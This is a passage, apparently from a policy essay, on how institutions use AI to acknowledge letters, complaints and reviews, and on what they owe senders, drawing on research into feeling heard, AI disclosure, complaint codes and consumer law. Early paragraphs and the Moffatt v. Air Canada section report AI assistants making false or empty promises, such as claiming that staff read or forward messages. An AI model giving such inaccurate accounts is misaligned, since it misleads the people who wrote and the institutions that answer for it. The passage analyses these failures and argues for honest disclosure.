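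With the duties divided like this, responsibility for a false reply depends on where the falsehood came from. If an office tells its assistant that staff read everything, and they don't, the office is to blame when the assistant repeats it. If the office describes the tally accurately but the assistant tells the tenant that her story moved the representative, the developer is mainly at fault, though the office should have tested some replies before sending thousands. If the office doesn't say what happens to messages and the assistant falsely claims that someone reads them, both are at fault. In Brooks's case, OpenAI was both the developer and the institution, so it alone was to blame.

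The institution's workload also depends on which model it chooses. A small model is cheap for bulk mail, but an office that uses one should expect to check its replies before they go out. A stronger model's replies need less checking, but still some. If GPT-6.1 Sol made false or empty promises as often in replies to a legislator's mail as it did in the test, 5,000 replies would include about 220 such promises.

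## How people react when they learn their input counted little

An office that tells people it only counted their letters might get angry replies, or it might find that most people don't mind. Two lines of research help predict which. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people react when they can state a view but can't change the decision. More recent research mostly tests how people react when they learn that an AI system wrote to them. Neither directly tests how people react when told how their messages were handled.

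### Having a say too late to matter

People judge a procedure as fairer when they get to state their views, a finding psychologists call the voice effect. One explanation is that people want a say because it helps them get what they want. Another is that they take being asked as a sign of respect. If only the first is right, telling people that their messages can't change anything would remove all the value of sending them. If the second is also right, some of that value would remain.

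Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with 179 students. Before the students did a task, an experimenter set each of them a goal for how much to get done. Some gave their views before the experimenter set the goal. Others gave their views after hearing the goal, when it was too late to affect it. The rest had no chance to comment.

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. How much control the students felt they had explained only part of the difference. People therefore seem to value having a say even when it comes too late to change the decision.

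This is the closest the older research comes to honestly telling someone "your letter won't affect the vote". But the experimenter had asked for the students' views and listened to them. If an office only tallies the tenant's letter, no one listens to her either, and the experiment doesn't show how she would react to learning that. The students also had much less to lose than someone whose landlord has kept her deposit.

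Being heard only after a decision is made doesn't always bother people. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* describes two laboratory experiments that varied when people could speak and how confident their leader was. People who spoke after the decision had more negative feelings and were more willing to withdraw than people who spoke before it, but only under a confident leader. Perhaps people resent a pointless invitation to speak most when it comes from somebody who seems able to act on what they say. If so, a government department that asks for comments too late may annoy people more than a struggling residents' association that does the same.

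In a 1987 study of people's dealings with the police and courts, Tom Tyler found that speaking without control over the outcome made people feel more fairly treated only if they believed the authority had considered what they said. When an office only tallies messages, a warm reply encourages that belief, but a truthful account of the tally would remove it.

Tyler's result is hard to reconcile with the students who still valued speaking after the decision. Perhaps they thought the experimenter was taking their views seriously even though the goal was already set. People also have more at stake with the police than in a laboratory, so Tyler's result is probably the better guide to how the tenant would react.

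A good explanation might soften the news that a message counted little. In *Beyond 'Voice'*, Bies surveyed 102 employed people, who rated procedures as fairer when they had a say, when the decision-maker gave a justification, and when the decision-maker seemed sincere. The survey can't show that the justification caused the higher ratings, since people who think a decision was fair may also remember their boss as sincere. If justifications do raise ratings, an office could seem fairer by adding that it gets more than a thousand letters a week and can't read them all, provided that is true.

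People's reactions also depend on what they expect. In experiments that Kees van den Bos, Riël Vermunt and Henk Wilke published in 1996, some participants were told in advance not to expect a chance to give their opinion, and for them the usual advantage of having a say disappeared. This is a reason to explain how messages are handled on the same page where people write them, so that they can read the explanation before they spend time writing.

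### When people suspect that nobody is listening

Pseudo voice means inviting people to give their views without intending to consider them. The usual example is a suggestion box that nobody empties. In an article for LSE, the psychologist Gerdien de Vries describes a 2012 study of pseudo voice that she published with Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel. They surveyed 137 employees and 14 managers at a Dutch healthcare institution.

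Employees who reported more opportunity to influence decisions generally said they spoke up more often (a regression coefficient of 0.30). This link was weaker among employees who thought their manager disregarded more of what they said (an interaction of −0.21). Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict with their colleagues.

These are correlations from a single survey, and the cause could run the other way, because people who rarely speak up may come to feel ignored. Employees at the institution also rated their managers' disregard at an average of only 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 7, so we can learn little from the study about places where most input is ignored.

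Managers rated the disregard at 2.50, which was 0.42 points higher than employees did. De Vries concludes that "employees were more frequently deceived than they thought", although a difference this small among only 14 managers is weak evidence. The conclusion does fit the argument she and her colleagues make that pseudo voice works. People who believe that their manager is considering their views feel respected and fairly treated, even if the belief is false, until they notice that it is.

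The researchers expect employees to notice before long if a manager keeps asking for their input and ignoring it. They didn't follow anyone over time, but this is plausible in a workplace. For example, a nurse who suggests a new shift pattern in March can check the April rota to see whether it was adopted.

Managers have a selfish reason not to fake an interest in their employees' views, a practice called pseudo voice, because they will probably get caught. People who write to institutions are much less likely to catch it, since they rarely find out what happened to their letters. An institution such as a legislator's office could therefore benefit from pseudo voice for a very long time, and the risk of getting caught can't be relied on to keep it honest.

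De Vries and her colleagues also point out that people can suspect pseudo voice where there is none, especially if they get no feedback on how their input was used. So an office that does weigh people's letters can benefit from telling them how it handled those letters.

### Feeling heard by an AI system

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak varied both who wrote a reply and who the recipient believed wrote it. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, even if the words were identical.

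The two effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, a later paper, notes that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when every reply was correctly labelled as AI or human.

Other researchers have since found the same pattern. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared answers that physicians and a chatbot had given on an online forum. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. Who wrote an answer and who people believed wrote it both had a large effect on its score, and neither effect depended on the other. The highest scores therefore went to chatbot answers that people believed a physician had written.

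An office gets that combination when it sends a sympathetic letter written by a chatbot with the representative's signature. If these results carry over, the reply that makes constituents feel most heard also misleads them about who read their message.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes another replication, in which AI wrote all the replies and researchers labelled them at random. People rated the replies labelled as human as more empathetic. But the more they suspected that AI had edited those replies, the less credit they gave them, so doubt alone can reduce the label's effect.

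Telling people that a human was also involved may not help much. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice that supposedly came from a human, an AI system, or both. They rated the human's advice 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy than the AI's, and 0.26 higher than the joint advice. The joint advice was rated no higher than the AI's.

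There is also good evidence that people can find it comforting to know that support comes from AI. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, ran six studies with 3,341 people who had experienced small social slights, such as a rude remark, or imagined experiencing them. People who got support from AI worried less about what the supporter thought of them and felt better as a result. They also expected little empathy from AI and got more than they expected, which made its support seem more effective. The studies measured only how people felt immediately afterwards.

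Some people who write to institutions may feel this relief, for instance when they have to explain a debt. But the tenant wants somebody to judge her idea of a 14-day deadline. She gains nothing from AI not judging her if nobody else will judge the idea either.

People's reactions to an AI label are a poor guide to how they would react to learning how their message was handled. In research on feeling heard, participants came for the reply, and a label changed only what they believed about its author. The tenant wanted her letter to reach someone who votes on the bill. Learning that it won't could upset her much more than learning that software wrote the thank-you note. Someone who wrote mainly to vent frustration might hardly mind.

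### Replies from legislators

Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, then both at Cornell, ran the best-known experiments on AI replies to constituents. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes the first one. Participants saw several replies to a constituent's message and rated whether they could trust the legislator. AI had written some replies alone and others with varying amounts of human help, and only some participants learned that AI was involved. Generic boilerplate received low trust ratings, while AI-assisted replies received much higher ones, particularly those with human involvement.

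In a companion study, *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023), 120 people played legislative staffers and answered constituents' letters, some of them with drafts from GPT-3. Another 1,000 people then rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the raters saw a label on the AI replies stating that an AI communication tool had generated elements of the text.

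| Reply | Without AI label | With AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators' generic auto-reply | 0.24 | |
| Written by a person without AI | 0.57 | |
| Full AI draft that a person could edit | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| AI draft with no human editing | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The label lowered the ratings by 0.04 and 0.06. The first drop could be chance (p = 0.08). The paper gives p = 0.07 for the second, but the test statistic it reports, 2.67, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, so that drop is probably real. Either way, the label lowered ratings far less than sending a form letter did. Even a labelled AI draft that nobody had edited scored more than twice as high as the generic auto-reply.

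This result seems encouraging for an office that wants to be open about using AI, but the label gave no information about what the office had done with the constituent's letter. Raters may have liked the tailored replies partly because they assumed somebody had read the letter. If so, disclosing how the letter was handled would remove part of what they liked. They were also rating replies to other people's letters, which is less personal than reading a reply to one's own.

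Among the people who played staffers, those who got full drafts finished three replies in about 8.5 minutes, compared with 16.4 minutes for those without AI, and sent about a quarter of the drafts unedited. The participants were keen to use such a tool for their own email but less comfortable with the idea of their legislators using it to answer them, which hints at how recipients might feel.

People may also accept AI in politics without thinking that anyone listens to them. Purdue University describes an experiment in which participants expected legislators to pay less attention to emails because of generative AI, yet still supported its use in political communication. One possible explanation is that they saw no good alternative. So an office shouldn't take constituents' approval of its chatbot as a sign that they feel heard.

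Current models write far better letters than GPT-3 did. This should widen the gap between tailored replies and form letters, though people may also have become warier since then. The old label effects are therefore not a safe guide to how people would react to an acknowledgement in 2026.

### What AI disclosure does to trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, the largest set on AI disclosure and trust. In each experiment, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted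 a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

Schilke and Reimann tried gentler wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's work, but trust still fell. It fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), traced the loss to impressions that someone who discloses AI use is working in an unusual way, is less committed to the job, and is less authentic. A second experiment confirmed the pattern.

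*The disclosure dilemma* (2025), a study of public health messages with 1,500 participants, found similar results. People who were told up front that AI had written the messages found them less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but thought no less of the institution. People who found out afterwards thought the source was less trustworthy and less transparent. Nobody seems to have suspected AI unless told.

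Exposure damages trust more than disclosure does, but the damage from disclosure is certain, while exposure may never happen. If, to invent some figures, disclosure lowered trust in an office by 16 points and exposure lowered it by 25, silence would do less damage on average unless the chance of exposure were above 64%. Most offices that tally mail probably face a much smaller chance, so the case for telling people has to rest mainly on what they are owed.

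A fall in trust isn't always a bad result. In many of these experiments the work was the same with or without the disclosure, so the fall looks at least partly unfair. Disclosing how a message was handled is different because it bears directly on what people trusted the office to do. If the tenant trusted her representative's office to read her letter and the office only tallied it, she trusted it too much, and lowering her trust corrects a mistake.

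Disclosing that a reply is AI-generated might not be enough to correct that mistake. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labeled messages were as persuasive as unlabeled ones. A tailored reply may likewise be just as convincing with a label.

### How much detail people want

The best evidence on whether a long disclosure does more damage than a short one is a small study of news readers. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people short articles that AI had edited or largely written. Everyone first read articles with no disclosure. One group then saw a single line about AI at the top of each article, while the other saw a paragraph with a description of what the AI had done, a statement that a human had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors.

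The single-line disclosure made no clear difference to trust. With the paragraph-long disclosure, trust in lifestyle articles fell from 9.9 to 9.2 on a scale from 3 to 15, while trust in political articles didn't change. Readers said they would subscribe to the outlet after 17 of 34 sessions without a disclosure, 14 of 32 with the single line, and 10 of 36 with the paragraph. The overall drop for the paragraph narrowly missed statistical significance.

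For lightly edited articles, the one-line disclosure mentioned an extra layer of editing, while the paragraph listed help with structure, language and fact-checking, so its readers had reason to think that AI had done more. The researchers also excluded six people who hadn't noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, even though everyone had been instructed to read it. Constituents skimming a reply on their phones would presumably miss a disclosure more often.

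Yet 22 of the 34 remaining participants preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred the single line wanted the option to see more detail. People also checked an article's source more often when they saw a disclosure, though they said this was mostly because the topic interested them. People can reasonably want information that lowers their trust. A reader who learns more about how an outlet works can better decide whether to pay for it, and a constituent who learns about the tally can decide whether to phone instead.

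### Mistakes that disclosure can correct

Some people dislike AI disclosures because they misunderstand them. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. This was because people assumed AI had done all the work. A more specific label could correct that assumption, although the experiments on trust and medical advice suggest that mentioning a human's involvement won't always help.

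Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, separate such mistakes from objections that the truth wouldn't remove. They had a voice chatbot interview 15 university students about their use of AI, and a researcher then asked the students about the experience. Accurate information could change beliefs like one student's assumption that the bot was following a script, when it was making up most of what it said, or another's worry that it was monitoring every piece of information.

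Other students objected to what using a bot as an interviewer implied. One thought an AI interview suggested "the company didn't have time to sit down". The students were mostly imagining job interviews, which the researchers hadn't mentioned, so they were guessing how they would feel. But no description of the software would answer the objection, because the student had understood the situation correctly.

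The same distinction helps predict how people will react to learning how their messages are handled. Their reactions should depend on what they believed before. Suppose an office's staff read one letter in fifty and tally the rest. A constituent who thought there was a 50% chance that someone would read her letter will be disappointed to learn that the chance is 2%. A cynic who thought the office deleted everything may be pleasantly surprised that it keeps a count. But if the tenant minds that nobody thought her letter was worth three minutes, the disclosure will only confirm it.

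Zhang and colleagues also found that students who praised the bot's listening pointed to the moments when it paraphrased what they had said, which it did in only 7% of its 428 turns. It gave a bare acknowledgement, such as "wow, that's interesting", in 27% of turns, and several students found the repetition hollow. All the students knew they were talking to a bot. This is a small study of one older model, but it suggests that a tailored acknowledgement can make people feel heard even when they are told that AI wrote it.

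### An experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to have used real acknowledgements to tell senders truthfully how their messages were handled, then measured their reactions. In the voice experiments, a person listened to the participants. The AI experiments disclosed who had written a reply, not what would happen to a letter the participants cared about. A few legislators' offices could run such a study without much trouble.

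The offices could extend the test of generic against tailored replies by telling half the people who get each kind how their message was handled. Everyone who writes their own letter about a bill would get one of the four resulting replies at random. All four would state that AI wrote the reply, so the AI disclosure couldn't explain any differences.

| | No handling disclosure | Handling disclosure |
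|---|---|---|
| **Bare receipt** | Confirms that the letter arrived | Adds that the office counts letters and staff read about one in fifty |
| **Tailored reply** | Mentions details from the letter | Mentions details and adds the same sentence about counting |

The disclosure would have to be true, and the staff who handle the letters shouldn't know who received which reply. The top row shows how people react to the disclosure when the office has given them no reason to think anyone read their letter. The bottom row shows whether one plain sentence can correct the impression a tailored reply creates, or whether people remember only the kind words about their deposit.

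Three days later, researchers would ask senders how likely it is that a person read their letter, how fairly the office treated them, how much they trust it, and whether they would write again. The true answer to the first question is 2%, so the researchers could measure each group's accuracy as well as its satisfaction. The offices' records would show who phoned, wrote again or asked for a meeting in the next six months. In a second survey, researchers could ask senders whether they had taken their argument to the bill's sponsor or a newspaper.

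The medical advice study gives a rough idea of the sample needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.27² ≈ 215 people

The four groups together need 860 survey answers, which would take 4,300 senders if one in five answers. An average House office gets about 1,250 emails a week, and perhaps 125 to 375 of them aren't form emails. One office would need about three to eight months, or longer if many of those emails aren't about bills, but several offices together could finish much sooner. People who are angry about the disclosure might be more likely to ignore the survey, or more eager to fill it in. The office's records don't have this problem because they cover everyone.

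A month after the first survey, the offices should tell the two groups that weren't told how their letters were handled what happened to them. This would leave nobody misled and allow a second experiment, in which researchers ask all four groups about trust again and compare people who heard about the tally immediately with those who heard later. If disclosing how letters were handled affects trust the way disclosing AI use does, those who heard later will trust the office less, and the group that first got a tailored reply will trust it least.

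The offices could also test telling people before they write, by showing the sentence about counting above the contact form on their websites to a random half of visitors. If the 1996 experiments on expectations are a good guide, people who see the sentence and still write should mind the tally less than those who learn about it from the reply. Researchers should also check how many visitors leave without writing, and whether those who do write send shorter letters.

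Lower satisfaction wouldn't by itself be a reason to keep quiet, particularly if people's beliefs became more accurate and more of them took their arguments to someone who would read them. It would be more worrying if people stopped contacting the office about anything. Staff do read requests for help with a late benefit payment, but someone who learns that nobody reads letters about bills might wrongly conclude that nobody reads those requests either. The survey should include a direct question about this.

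Offices that volunteer for the experiment would probably be the ones with the least to hide, and their constituents might take the news better than most. Researchers could partly correct for this by recruiting offices that vary widely in how they handle mail, including some that read nearly everything. The disclosure from those offices would be good news, and the experiment would show whether people believe it when it comes in a letter from a chatbot.

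## What complaint-handling standards and the law already require

Some institutions already have to tell people what happened to their messages, even when the news is unwelcome. If a customer complains that a British bank took £40 from her account by mistake, the bank must acknowledge the complaint, keep her informed of its progress and give her an answer with reasons. If she writes to suggest that the bank offer a better savings account, the complaint rules don't apply, and the bank can thank her and do nothing else.

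### Complaints and feedback

The usual definitions of complaints and feedback come from *Quality management* (2018), a voluntary guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, better known as ISO 10002. It defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction to which the person explicitly or implicitly expects a response or resolution, and feedback as opinions, comments and expressions of interest. The Australian version, which Funds in Court's *Feedback or Complaint?* quotes, adds expressions of concern to feedback, so a person can express concern about a service without making a complaint.

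By these definitions, the tenant's 400 words about the housing bill are not a complaint, because she is unhappy with her landlord and not with her representative's office. If she wrote again to object that the office had ignored her, that second message would be a complaint. Maria's review of the blender with the cracked lid is harder to classify. She is clearly dissatisfied, but the seller could argue that she wrote it for other shoppers and expects no answer.

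An organisation that follows ISO 10002 should acknowledge each complaint immediately and keep the complainant informed. The standard has separate clauses for the other steps, which are assessing the complaint, investigating it, responding and communicating the decision, according to the contents list published by DIN, the German standards body.

Under the UK Financial Conduct Authority's binding *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules*, a bank, insurer or other financial firm must promptly send a written acknowledgement with "early reassurance that it has received the complaint and is dealing with it". The acknowledgement must also give the deadline for a reply, which is 15 business days for most complaints about payments and eight weeks for most others. The firm must then keep the customer informed of progress. Its final response must accept the complaint, offer to put things right without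 accepting it, or reject it with reasons. The response must also tell the customer how to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with firms.

A chatbot can send this acknowledgement within seconds, but the words "is dealing with it" are true only if the complaint has gone into a process that will produce an answer.

Social landlords in England must do more under the Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code* (2024). If the tenant rents from a housing association and complains to it about damp, the landlord has five working days to acknowledge her complaint, and must set out how it understands the problem, what she wants done, and which parts it is responsible for. Staff must consider all the relevant evidence carefully, and she should normally get a full response within another ten working days. The response must address every point in the landlord's statement of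 her complaint, with reasons. If she is still unhappy, a different person must review the complaint.

So the landlord has to repeat the tenant's details to her, much as the AI reply about the housing bill did. But here the tenant can use the details to check whether the landlord has understood her, and the landlord must then answer each point. An AI system could honestly write an acknowledgement like this.

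If she mentions the damp only in a satisfaction survey, the landlord doesn't have to treat it as a complaint, but it should, where possible, tell her how to make one. Other institutions could copy this modest form of handling disclosure, since it directs people to a place where their message will count for more.

English councils have a weaker version, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code*. It is "advice and guidance", which councils should consider and need a good reason to reject. The ombudsman proposed making the code mandatory, but in August 2025 the government only encouraged councils to adopt its principles voluntarily, according to the government's page on the *Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman Complaint Handling Code*.

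### When AI writes the reply to a complaint

None of these rules requires an institution to disclose that AI wrote its reply, and some institutions already use AI to write replies. In The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*, a South African financial ombud says it receives complaints written with AI about companies that also use AI to reply. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* lists complaints handling among the uses of AI that British firms are testing with the FCA.

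Most of the recent guidance is about complainants who use AI. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) suggests that agencies tell a complainant, "It looks like you may have used AI", and ask them to describe the problem in their own words. It doesn't suggest that agencies tell complainants about their own use of AI. In *AI and complaints*, Hearn (2026) advises accountants to acknowledge the complaint, identify the issues, set out the next steps and keep the response human. In *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, the law firm CMS also urges caution about AI replies, because they can breach confidentiality, introduce errors and inflame the dispute with their impersonal tone. This advice is sensible, but it is about the quality of the reply and doesn't cover what the reply should disclose.

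The strongest commitment to disclosure comes from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which investigates complaints about UK government departments and the NHS in England. According to PHSO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026), complainants have a right to know when PHSO used AI, what role it played and how much human oversight there was. After initial triage, people make all decisions on complaints. Staff must make text written entirely by AI clearly distinguishable, but this doesn't prevent them from using tools to help with drafting.

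PHSO bases these rights on a generous reading of data protection law. The law's specific safeguards for automation cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Software might make such a decision when it refuses a complaint, but it almost certainly doesn't when it adds the tenant to a count in favour of a bill.

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman uses AI to register, categorise and triage complaints, but an officer always writes the letters to complainants. This avoids part of the problem, because complainants can be sure a person wrote their letter, though software may have set their complaint's place in the queue.

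Financial firms have less definite instructions. The FCA has long said it will not introduce AI-specific rules (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). Instead, its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice under the existing rules. In November, the FCA followed this with a statement on AI agents that warned firms to communicate transparently, according to O’Hanlon's *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (2026).

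The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) had made a more specific request, asking the FCA to expect firms to explain to customers how AI contributed to an outcome and to make clear that customers can ask for human review. It worried that automated triage could filter out complex cases or vulnerable people. In *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, its chief operating officer, Harris (2026), added that consumers must be able to understand how firms reached their decisions. The service was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI at the time. There may be few problems, but customers also can't easily complain about triage they don't know about.

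North Tyneside Council warns people, in a single sentence of its *Helpful guidance for writing your complaint*, that if a complaint is very long, repetitive or partly irrelevant, staff may summarise it and investigate only the main points. People can read this before they write, and it gives them a reason to put their main point first.

### Reports and appeals on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people report illegal content to the company that hosts it. Under Article 16, the company must confirm receipt without undue delay if the person gave contact details. Later it must tell them what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. If it used automated means to process the report or to decide, it must disclose this in the second message but need not do so in the receipt. Software may therefore read a report, decide on it and send the answer, as long as the company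 discloses the automation.

Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to let users complain about such decisions, whether the platform removed their post or rejected their report. The platform must give a reasoned decision on the complaint, made under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. But "supervision" is loose enough that an employee who approves a hundred suggested decisions in an hour may qualify, and Article 20 doesn't entitle users to know how long anyone spent on their complaint.

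In late 2020 Facebook removed a user's post criticising the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation in India. When the user appealed, Facebook replied with unusual frankness that it couldn't review the appeal because COVID-19 had temporarily reduced its capacity. The user then went to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. After the Board chose the case, Facebook concluded that the removal had been a mistake and restored the post. In its 2021 decision, the Board urged Facebook to return human review of appeals to its earlier level as soon as possible.

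This message was disappointing but useful, because it let the user stop waiting and try elsewhere. It would probably not satisfy Article 20 today, because an EU user is entitled to a decision on her complaint, not just an honest explanation of why she won't get one.

A platform can also limit what users can include in an appeal. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems didn't let users explain their disagreement or supply evidence. An appeal without an explanation records only that the user disagrees, much as a tally of letters records only which side each writer took.

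Neither article covers the "Not interested" button on YouTube, because clicking it neither reports illegal content nor challenges a decision about it.

### Officials who have to consider what people write

In some proceedings, officials have to consider what people tell them. The best-known American statement of this rule is in Morgan v. United States (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents alleged he had done so without hearing or reading their evidence and arguments. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear".

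Hughes allowed subordinates to take, sift and analyse the evidence. The Secretary didn't have to sit through the hearing, but he had to consider the evidence himself before deciding. The distinction between sitting through a hearing and considering the evidence is close to the one between reading a message and considering it.

The agents had trouble enforcing their right. In 1941, in a later round of the same dispute, the Supreme Court held that their lawyers should never have been allowed to question the Secretary about how he had studied the record. People in such proceedings are therefore entitled to consideration but usually can't find out whether they got it. Morgan also concerned a formal hearing about particular businesses' fees, so it gives no such right to someone who writes a letter about a bill.

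The rules for making federal regulations offer the public more. A US agency that proposes a regulation usually has to invite comments, and in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015) the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency must consider and respond to significant ones. A comment's significance depends on its content, roughly whether the agency would need to change the regulation if the comment were right. The number of people who made the point matters much less. If the invented housing bill were an agency's regulation, the three people who noticed the word "and" would have a strong claim to an answer, while 3,500 people who wrote only "I support this" would have almost none.

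Ohio v. EPA (2024) shows how demanding this can be. The Environmental Protection Agency based its plan to reduce ozone pollution that crosses state borders on which measures would be cost-effective across 23 states. Commenters warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out, and courts later put the plan on hold in about half of them. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan because the agency had probably not answered this concern adequately. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that the comments had raised the concern clearly enough, which suggests that a summary of the comments could easily miss it.

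The agency publishes its answers to comments with the final regulation and doesn't have to reply to anyone individually. A commenter who searches this long document may find her point there and learn how the agency handled it. If she doesn't find it, she can't tell whether officials thought it insignificant or never saw it.

British public bodies have a similar duty when they hold consultations. The Gunning principles come from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, and the UK Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. A public body must:

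1. consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
2. give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently
3. allow enough time for responses
4. conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

These principles don't entitle anyone to an acknowledgement or to an account of what happened to their response. The UK government's own 2018 consultation principles go slightly further, in that departments should publish the number of responses and explain how these informed the policy, normally within 12 weeks. But the 2018 principles have no legal force, and departments need only explain how they used the responses as a whole.

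### Whether an AI summary is enough

Courts don't seem to have ruled on whether officials can meet these duties by reading an AI-written summary. But in a 1984 case about freight rates, National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. ICC, a federal appeals court accepted that commissioners could rely on their staff's summaries of comments. It also warned that a summary could distort the comments so badly that commissioners who relied on it would fail in their duty.

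The English Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2005, in a case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. It said a minister doesn't have to know everything the officials know, but does have to know anything so relevant that the decision would be unlawful without it. The minister also can't claim to have considered something merely because an official knew about it.

These rulings make it plausible that an AI summary could be enough. If commissioners can rely on a clerk's synopsis, it is hard to see why an equally accurate one from a language model would be unlawful. But the important points must reach the person deciding, and under the kava-kava ruling, a minister hasn't considered an important point that the summary leaves out. If a model extracts the drafting mistake into a database that nobody opens, the minister hasn't considered it either, just as if only a junior official had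 known about it.

A list of common themes is risky because both systems protect important points that hardly anyone makes, and the evidence on AI summaries is weakest for those points. An official who relies on such a list should at least have staff search for rare but serious points, and should be able to trace each theme back to the original responses. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that AI group comments by issue, which would fit the American duty well because the agency has to answer the points raised rather than each person who commented.

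I think a minister can use an AI summary and still consider letters "conscientiously", even if the word describes an effort that only a person can make. A minister who reads an accurate summary, asks about the odd points in it and changes the proposal has been more conscientious than one who skims a stack of letters. But somebody has to have checked the summary, or the minister can't know that it is accurate.

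Public bodies can also create duties for themselves. In an article for Local Government Lawyer, solicitors at Sharpe Pritchard point out that a published complaints procedure may give people a legitimate expectation that the body will follow it. Undisclosed or inconsistent use of AI could then make the process unfair, particularly where the decision affects someone's reputation or legal entitlements. By the same reasoning, a department that promises on its consultation page that "officials will read every response" might be bound by that promise.

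To challenge any of this, people first have to find out what happened, and one way to do that in the UK is a freedom of information request. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, by the information rights regulator, the ICO, explains that people can request text that a public authority's staff generate with AI for work, along with the staff's prompts. A respondent could therefore ask for the instructions a department gave the model that summarised a consultation. If the model was instructed to ignore themes below a certain frequency, she would know that her unusual point was probably left out of the summary. But departments can refuse requests that cost too much to answer, and some exemptions protect policy-making.

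### False promises to customers

Consumer law treats some omissions as deception, though its test is narrower than the ones philosophers use. In the EU, Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bars traders from omitting material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed "transactional decision", if the omission is likely to change that decision. Transactional decisions include buying a product, keeping it and using a contractual right, such as the right to return it.

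Suppose the seller's chatbot tells Maria that it will share her review with the team, and she keeps the blender because she expects a replacement lid. If the seller's software discards reviews, the reply may well have misled her into a transactional decision. If the chatbot only thanks her for the review, without saying that nobody will read it, she has a much weaker case, because knowing that probably wouldn't have changed whether she kept the blender.

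The US Federal Trade Commission takes a similar approach. Its 1983 policy on deception defines a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do about a product. In the International Harvester case the next year, the Commission distinguished half-truths, which can be deceptive, from pure omissions, where a seller says nothing. The company had failed to warn farmers properly that its tractors could spray hot fuel, and the Commission found its silence unfair but not deceptive.

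Pure silence counts as unfair only if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid. Burning fuel meets that standard, but an unread suggestion about a blender doesn't. So a company that only sends receipts for feedback faces little risk under either set of rules, while one that falsely promises to pass feedback on faces more. Neither set applies to a legislator answering mail about a bill, since the legislator isn't selling anything.

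A chatbot's false statement can also make a company liable for a customer's losses. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for advice its chatbot had given Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died. The chatbot told Moffatt to book at full price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but Air Canada didn't allow applications after travel, as another page on its website explained.

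Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

This reasoning also fits an assistant that falsely claims to have forwarded a message. But Moffatt had to prove a false statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss, and won because the tribunal could calculate the loss from two fares. If an assistant falsely told the tenant that staff would read her letter, she might prove the first three and still have no loss to claim, because nobody can assign a monetary value to the phone call she didn't make. Small-claims decisions like this one also don't bind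 other courts.

### Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves

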